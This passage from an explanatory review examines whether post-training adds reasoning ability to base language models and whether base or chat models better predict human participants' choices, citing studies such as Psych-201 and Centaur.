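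Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around the problem by using a few solutions from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they identified problems that a model rarely or never solved in 256 attempts, trained it on worked solutions to 20 of them, and then used reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Several of the starting models were already chat models, so the study is mainly about adding reasoning ability to post-trained models. The result fits the distillation result, because in both cases the new solutions came from outside the model.

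Researchers disagree about whether longer training can do the same without a teacher. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that more training narrowed the range in their runs. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

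But Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a larger number of others stopped being solvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

Even 256 failures don't prove that a base model lacks an ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.2% of attempts has about a 60% chance of failing all 256. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that reads images went from solving two-step mazes to solving mazes of about six steps after reinforcement learning. The base model succeeded in under 1% of attempts at anything longer than two steps. But a model with a 0.5% success rate would have about a 72% chance of solving a maze at least once in 256 attempts, so the improvement could be a large gain in reliability rather than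 a new ability.

On easy problems, the evidence more clearly suggests that fine-tuning makes a model more reliable at reasoning it could already do. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen2.5-Math model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Short training mostly improved the format of the answers, and longer training also improved reasoning modestly. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus that reinforcement learning improves the selection of correct answers on problems the base model can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of its ability.

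### Self-correction before reinforcement learning

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base. During training, the model's solutions grew longer, and it began to stop and correct itself. Many people took this as a sign that it had learned to reflect.

Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3-Base 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" and went back over its work. They counted a solution as self-correcting only if it contained one of a short list of phrases and GPT-4o-mini also classified it as self-correcting, because a phrase like "check again" can also describe an ordinary step in a calculation. This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning created the behaviour, since DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least chat-like of the base models they tested.

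R1-Zero corrected itself more often, but that did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem, and on nearly half the problems, the solutions with self-correction were no more accurate than those without it.

Longer solutions are not clear evidence of better reasoning either. GRPO divides each solution's contribution by its length, so a long wrong solution gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. R1-Zero's wrong solutions averaged about 8,200 characters and its correct ones about 5,000, although harder problems probably explain some of the difference.

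### Supplying the timing from outside

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested the third claim by using a reasoning model to guide its base model. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's solutions into kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that, when added, made the base model take that kind of step. As the base model wrote a solution, the reasoning model processed the same text, and its activity determined which direction to add and when.

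They measured how much of the gap this closed:

recovery = (steered score − base score) / (reasoning model's score − base score)

On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 61.1%, and steering raised its score to 81.8%. The reasoning model scored 95.8%, so steering recovered about 60% of the gap between the two models. Over three tests, recovery averaged about 76% for four reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but only about 8% for four distilled ones. In two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%, and adding random directions made the base model worse.

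The first version of the paper drew a conclusion about reasoning models in general, based mostly on distilled ones. The 2026 revision limits that conclusion to reinforcement learning and suggests that distillation also changes how a model carries out the steps.

The steered model still gets a lot of help from the reasoning model. Venhoff and colleagues trained the directions on the reasoning model's own text and partly used its activity to set how strongly they steered. The steps may therefore contain some of what the reasoning model learned. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) suggests a further limit. It found a direction in a base model that made the reasoning model go back and revise its work when added, but adding it to the base model had no such effect.

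Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found that the base and trained models usually prefer the same next token. They had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model write solutions to 120 AIME problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was at about 4% of positions.

| Method | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
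| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model's own first choice where the models differed, after the same opening | 14.7% |
| Trained model's first choice where they differed | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Borrowing 4% of the tokens recovered about 90% of the gain, so the base model could generate most of the text. With 256 attempts each, the mixed model also solved more problems than the trained model (67.5% compared with 61.4%). But a token at a turning point can reflect much mathematical judgement. Inserting words like "Wait" by a fixed rule did not have the same effect, so learning when to reason involves more than learning to pause.

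### How much of the gain survives a fair format

In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, starting the base model's solutions with the word "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain from fine-tuning. The base model had previously opened its solutions in many different ways, sometimes by continuing the chat template, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning came from opening the solution better.

Liu and colleagues' comparison of prompt formats allows a similar check, because they also tested the Qwen2.5-Math models after reinforcement learning. These are the average scores:

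| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Base model, bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 42.1 | 51.4 |

With the chat template, reinforcement learning seems to add 17.9 points to the smaller model's score and 24.9 to the larger model's. Compared with each base model's score in its best format, the gains are 9.0 and 13.2 points, about half as large.

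Test conditions may also affect the steering results. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored 92.6% on school mathematics problems in the first version of Venhoff and colleagues' paper, but about 69.5% in the revision. The weights were the same, so something about the prompting, sampling or marking must have changed. The lower starting score leaves a much larger gap for steering to close, and some of that gap may have little to do with reasoning.

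Format matters just as much for psychological tasks such as false-belief tests. In a typical story, Anna puts her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them to a basket while she is out. A child who understands that Anna has a false belief will say she'll look in the drawer. Pass@k can't measure this ability, because a model that picks one of the two places at random will be right at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time.

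A better test pairs each story with one in which Anna watches Ben move the keys, and counts a success only if the model gets both right. A model that always names the drawer then scores zero, and one that guesses randomly between the drawer and the basket scores 25% on average. For a base model, the story can end with "Anna will look for her keys in the", and the researcher can compare the probabilities of "drawer" and "basket". The chat model should get both this version and the usual question in its template. Asking separately where the keys are at the end of the story shows whether the model followed it.

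If the base model passes the sentence version and fails only the question version, fine-tuning probably taught it to answer questions. If it follows the story but fails the pairs in every format, and its chat version passes, the case that fine-tuning added the ability is much stronger. Running both models at several sizes would show whether the gap closes as base models get larger. For a pass to be evidence of reasoning, the stories would need to vary, because Chan and colleagues found that base models can produce valid conclusions by copying a pattern of words.

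### Whether more reasoning removes biases

If post-training makes models reason more reliably, the extra reasoning might also correct their biases, as careful thought sometimes does in people. *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, from October 2026, tested this with 30 management decisions covering six biases. It compared reasoning models with similar models that answer directly, in the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Where the models allowed it, it also limited reasoning to 0, 1,024, 4,096 or 8,192 tokens.

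The score was how far a misleading feature in the question shifted a model's average answer, as a share of the answer scale. Ignoring the direction of the shift, the reasoning models' scores were 0.031 higher on average than those of the models that answered directly. The 95% interval was −0.010 to 0.074, so the result is compatible with no difference but not with a large reduction in bias. No model's bias fell reliably as it reasoned longer.

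Anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an answer, was the only bias that clearly went in the same direction as in humans, with an average score of 0.163. The framing effect went in the opposite direction, at −0.336. The wording still changed the models' answers, but a test for only the human version of the effect would have missed this.

The limits on reasoning did not work as intended. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 620 on average and GPT-5.1 about 118. The DeepSeek and Qwen reasoning models often exceeded the lowest limit. The study therefore covers fairly short reasoning, and reporting only the limits would have greatly overstated how much the models reasoned. With five questions per bias, the study could also have missed a change in any one bias.

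Reasoning does reduce some biases other than anchoring, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for "no" in Huang's tests and ChatGPT-4's intuitive errors in Hagendorff and colleagues' puzzles. For anchoring, a direct instruction looked more promising than extra reasoning. Telling the models to restate every number in the question before answering lowered the average anchoring score on all five questions, but only by 0.015, and the change was not quite statistically significant.

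## Choosing a base or a chat model to stand in for human participants

Some researchers use language models in place of people, for example to try out an experiment before recruiting anyone. A model used this way should make the same choices as people, including mistakes, and about as often. Researchers therefore compare models by how much probability each one assigns to what real participants did. Base models usually do better than chat models on this measure, though it depends on the task.

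### Scoring a model on what each person did

Suppose ten people choose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, and eight of them take the certain money. A model's loss on one person's choice is its negative log-likelihood:

loss = −log P(what the person did)

The loss is close to zero if the model gave that choice a high probability, and large if it gave it a low one. These are the losses of three models, in natural logarithms:

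| Model's probability for the $3,000 | Loss on each of the eight | Loss on each of the two who gambled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.64 |

The second model has the lowest average because the probability it gives to taking the money matches the share of people who took it. The third model also rates taking the money as the more likely choice, so it predicts the same eight people correctly, but it scores much worse on the two who gambled.

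Average losses are hard to compare between experiments, because some human responses are much easier to predict than others. Cohen's d puts them on a common scale:

d = (chat model's average loss − base model's average loss) / standard deviation of the losses

Suppose the second model is a base model and the third is its chat version. Their losses have standard deviations of about 0.55 and 1.18, which give a pooled standard deviation of 0.92. Dividing the difference in mean loss, 0.14, by 0.92 gives a Cohen's d of about 0.15.

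### What post-training did to predictions of people

Binz and colleagues compared base and chat models on Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and found that the base model did better in almost every pairing. Each entry in the dataset is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one, the person sees compounds such as "bloodshed" and "westscheme" and presses a key to say whether each is an English word. The model predicts each answer after seeing the instructions and everything the person did up to that point.

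These are the average effects of post-training, where a positive d means that the post-trained model predicted people worse:

| Models compared with their base versions | Average d |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned models (Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3) | 0.11 |
| Reasoning models | 0.14 |
| Models that also read images | 0.07 |
| Qwen2, instruction-tuned | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5, instruction-tuned | 0.04 |
| Qwen3, instruction-tuned | 0.13 |
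| Qwen3.5, instruction-tuned | 0.16 |

The main results used no chat template. The chat models predicted people even less well with their templates, so the plain format does not explain the gap between base and chat models. That gap grew across Qwen generations, but Qwen's base models also got better at predicting people, so it could have widened without the chat models getting worse.

Post-training made models match human participants less well in every area of psychology that the dataset covers, with the largest drop in reasoning and psycholinguistics. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models suit language experiments because they are models of human language, and that training for correct answers replaces human shortcuts in reasoning. Both explanations are plausible but untested.

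If chat models did worse only because they are overconfident, like the third model in the invented example, they would still predict as many responses correctly as their base models. Binz and colleagues checked this on experiments with a fixed set of choices and found that the post-trained models predicted fewer correctly. Overconfidence therefore can't be the whole explanation, but it could be a large part. Rescaling each model's probabilities on one group of people, then comparing the models on another group, would show how large a part it is.

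Describing the participant hardly helped. Binz and colleagues put a short interview before each transcript, giving details such as the person's age, nationality, education and any clinical diagnosis. The benefit ranged from −0.02 to 0.02, and was no greater in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. However, the models already had the person's earlier answers, which may be more informative than their age, so a description might still help when a model has no earlier answers.

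### How large the effect is

Psychologists usually call a d of 0.2 small, so 0.11 and 0.14 are very small effects on a single response. They can still matter for a simulated study. In the invented example, 20 out of 100 simulated people gamble under one model and only five under the other, and the d between the models is 0.15. Simulating more people would not fix that error, because it is the same for each of them.

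The effect is also several times larger than the best result from participant descriptions, and avoiding it takes no extra work if the base model is available. A researcher with access to both versions should start with the base model for this kind of transcript, but shouldn't expect it to be much better in any one experiment.

### Where chat models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 families. The main test covered 10,050 decisions by people who played several rounds of bargaining, negotiation, persuasion or simple games such as the prisoner's dilemma. For each pair, the winner was the model whose probabilities correlated better with people's choices:

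| Task | Base model won | Chat model won |
|---|---|---|
| Games over several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Chat models were also more often the better stand-ins for people in the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games, before the players had any history. Format doesn't explain the base models' lead in the longer games, because they were still the better stand-ins five times as often as chat models when both received identical plain text.

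Shapira and colleagues think post-training moves a model towards what people should do. In the games played once, chat models' predictions were closer to the game theory solution than base models' predictions were, and people's choices were also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and return favours, which raters might not approve of in an assistant.

The lottery result seems to conflict with Psych-201, where post-training also made predictions of risky choices worse. One reason could be that the results use different measures. If people choose an option 40%, 50% and 60% of the time in three problems, a model that predicts 10%, 50% and 90% has a perfect correlation with them but a high loss. The other reason could be that a Psych-201 transcript contains the person's earlier choices, while the lottery prompts contained only one problem. A chat model may therefore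 be a reasonable choice for ranking single questions by how people will answer them, and a base model for predicting one person's choices through a long task.

### Why a model with a human bias can predict people worse

Fine-tuning strengthened the certainty effect in some models, which seems to conflict with the finding that it makes models less like people. Both can be true, because a bias score is a difference between two average rates, while loss depends on how close the model is to people in each version of the question. Here is an invented example:

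| | Takes the $3,000, neutral version | Takes the $3,000, biasing version | Bias score | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 70% | 0.20 | |
| Base model | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Chat model | 70% | 95% | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Only the chat model shows the textbook effect, but the base model predicts individuals better because its rates are closer to people's in both versions.

A bias test also usually asks one isolated question, which a base model may not answer. A transcript shows the model many earlier answers in the same format, so the model is much more likely to continue with another answer.

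The same distinction may explain why *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) concluded that RLHF makes models behave more like people. It compared models and people on summary measures such as risk-taking, and a model can match people's averages while predicting individual choices badly. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found a similar split among 20 models. General-purpose models predicted a population's average more accurately but understated how much people differ, whereas models trained on behavioural data preserved more of that variation.

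Another contrary result may come from the choice of models. In *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen tested three versions of GPT-3 davinci on language tasks such as subject–verb agreement. If the tuned versions were text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, their different pretraining, rather than human feedback, may have made them more human-like.

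### Reading times in base and instruction-tuned models

Comparing models on reading times doesn't require them to answer anything. Kuribayashi, Oseki and Baldwin (2023), in *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, extended the tests of surprisal to instruction-tuned models. They also used two kinds of entropy, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word.

As in the earlier tests, base models that were worse at predicting text fitted reading times better. In 32 of 34 results, the instruction-tuned model fitted reading times less well than this trend predicts for a base model equally good at predicting text. Tuning usually made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which on this trend should have improved their fit.

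The direct comparisons in this work are mixed, although Binz and colleagues cite it as showing that base models predict reading times better than their tuned versions. In the five matched pairs from Llama 2 and Falcon, tuning improved the fit to reading times in 15 comparisons and worsened it in 15. With surprisal alone, the tuned model did better in eight out of ten comparisons. Tuning mostly improved the fit for Falcon and mostly worsened it for Llama 2, possibly because only Llama 2's chat models had RLHF, though the families also differ in other ways.

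A better argument for base models is that small ones fit the data best. On the eye-tracking data, surprisal from a 125-million-parameter OPT model scored 15.65, compared with 11.18 for the best tuned model. Kuribayashi and colleagues also asked tuned models directly how hard each word would be to process, but this worked less well than using the models' probabilities.

These comparisons use the probabilities from a model's final layer. *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles* (2026) describes later evidence that inner layers can predict reading times better, so a model whose final layer predicts them poorly may still contain information about how people read.

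### Fine-tuning a model on people's choices

Post-training on people's behaviour can also make a model more like people. The best-known example is Centaur, the model that showed neither bias in Cheung and colleagues' moral dilemmas. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025, *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*) made it by training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. They used LoRA, adding weights equal to 0.15% of the original number, and scored the model only on its predictions of the people's responses.

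On people whose data Centaur had not seen, its average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama (effect size d = 0.20) and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. Three other versions of Llama, fine-tuned for purposes such as following instructions and reasoning, predicted people's behaviour no better than the base model. Centaur's advantage therefore came from the content of its fine-tuning rather than from fine-tuning in general.

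Centaur also improved on Llama in experiments outside its training data. Its loss was 0.51, compared with Llama's 0.63, when a familiar learning task had a new cover story, and 1.65 compared with 1.92 on logic questions, which Psych-101 leaves out. On new tasks from Psych-201, the average gain was 0.28, about twice the usual decline from post-training. The standard error was 0.10, so the true gain could be much smaller or larger.

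Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model, Chiron, both to predict individuals and to match the spread of answers in a population. It predicted individual behaviour up to 28.4% better than leading general-purpose models, and its estimates of experimental effect sizes had at least 82% less error.

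A small fine-tuned model can be enough for experiments similar to those in its training data. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned 14 models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on human data from Psych-101. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.188 across the eight models they compared most closely, while going from the smallest to the largest tuned Qwen3 model lowered it by only 0.019. Size mattered much more on 18 experiments outside the training data, where only three of the 14 tuned models beat the best base model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters. For a new kind of experiment, a large base model may be a better choice than a small model fine-tuned on human data.

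### Whether Centaur uses the task instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was relying on patterns in people's responses, such as repeating or alternating keys. For the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, they removed the instructions from the prompts, kept only the sequence of choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always answer "J".

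Centaur's predictions got worse each time, but it still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed or replaced with false ones, and on two tasks when it was given only the choices. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. Centaur is meant to predict what a participant does, and the transcript showed that the participant was not pressing "J" every time, so a good predictor should have ignored the instruction. The test without instructions is more worrying, because a researcher might change one sentence of the instructions to see how people would react, and Centaur's predictions may not change.

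Oh and Gobet's study partly answers the criticism, although it used smaller models trained on the same data and not Centaur itself. They removed information step by step from 27 experiments and measured how much of the models' advantage over guessing remained:

share retained = (loss from guessing − loss with less information) / (loss from guessing − loss with the full prompt)

| Information in the prompt | Share retained |
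|---|---|
| Full prompt | 100% |
| Instructions removed | 84% |
| Minimal instructions, with vague placeholders for what people saw and the results they got | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −26% |

A negative share means the model did worse than guessing. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5% of the total drop, and hiding what people saw and the results they got accounted for 75.7%. The models therefore depended on much more than the pattern of key presses, though they made little use of the instructions. Part of the larger drop may have occurred because a transcript full of phrases like "some points" is unlike anything the models had trained on.

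### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole participant

A model that predicts each choice well from a participant's real earlier choices may still be a poor substitute for the participant. In a simulation, the model bases each choice only on its own earlier ones, so its errors can build up.

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* with a two-option game. One option gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap halfway through. A program that usually repeats the previous choice will predict most of a player's choices, because players seldom switch. But if the program plays by itself, it will keep choosing the old option after the odds swap.

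Centaur had a similar problem. It predicted the choices of a simulated learner better than Meta's Llama 3.1 chat model did, but when each model played alone, Llama adapted to the swap more like the learner. In some runs, Centaur never adapted. In another task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not. The Centaur paper reported human-like exploration in the same task but used different measures, so the disagreement is unresolved.

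Predicting well is also weak evidence that a model thinks as people do. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one of Centaur's learning tasks, without training them on it. Some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

An imperfect simulator can still help researchers find theories to test. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) had AI agents propose theories of how people choose between two products, design experiments to tell the theories apart, and run them on Centaur. They then tested the two final theories on ten experiments with real people. The theories' prediction errors were 0.021 and 0.034, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for the two standard theories the agents started from. Theories the same system developed using those ten human experiments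 did slightly better, at 0.018.

Jagadish and colleagues explain that the simulator had to be right only about the behaviour on which the theories disagreed. They suggest using simulated participants in the early rounds, then switching to people when the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments become too different from Centaur's training data.
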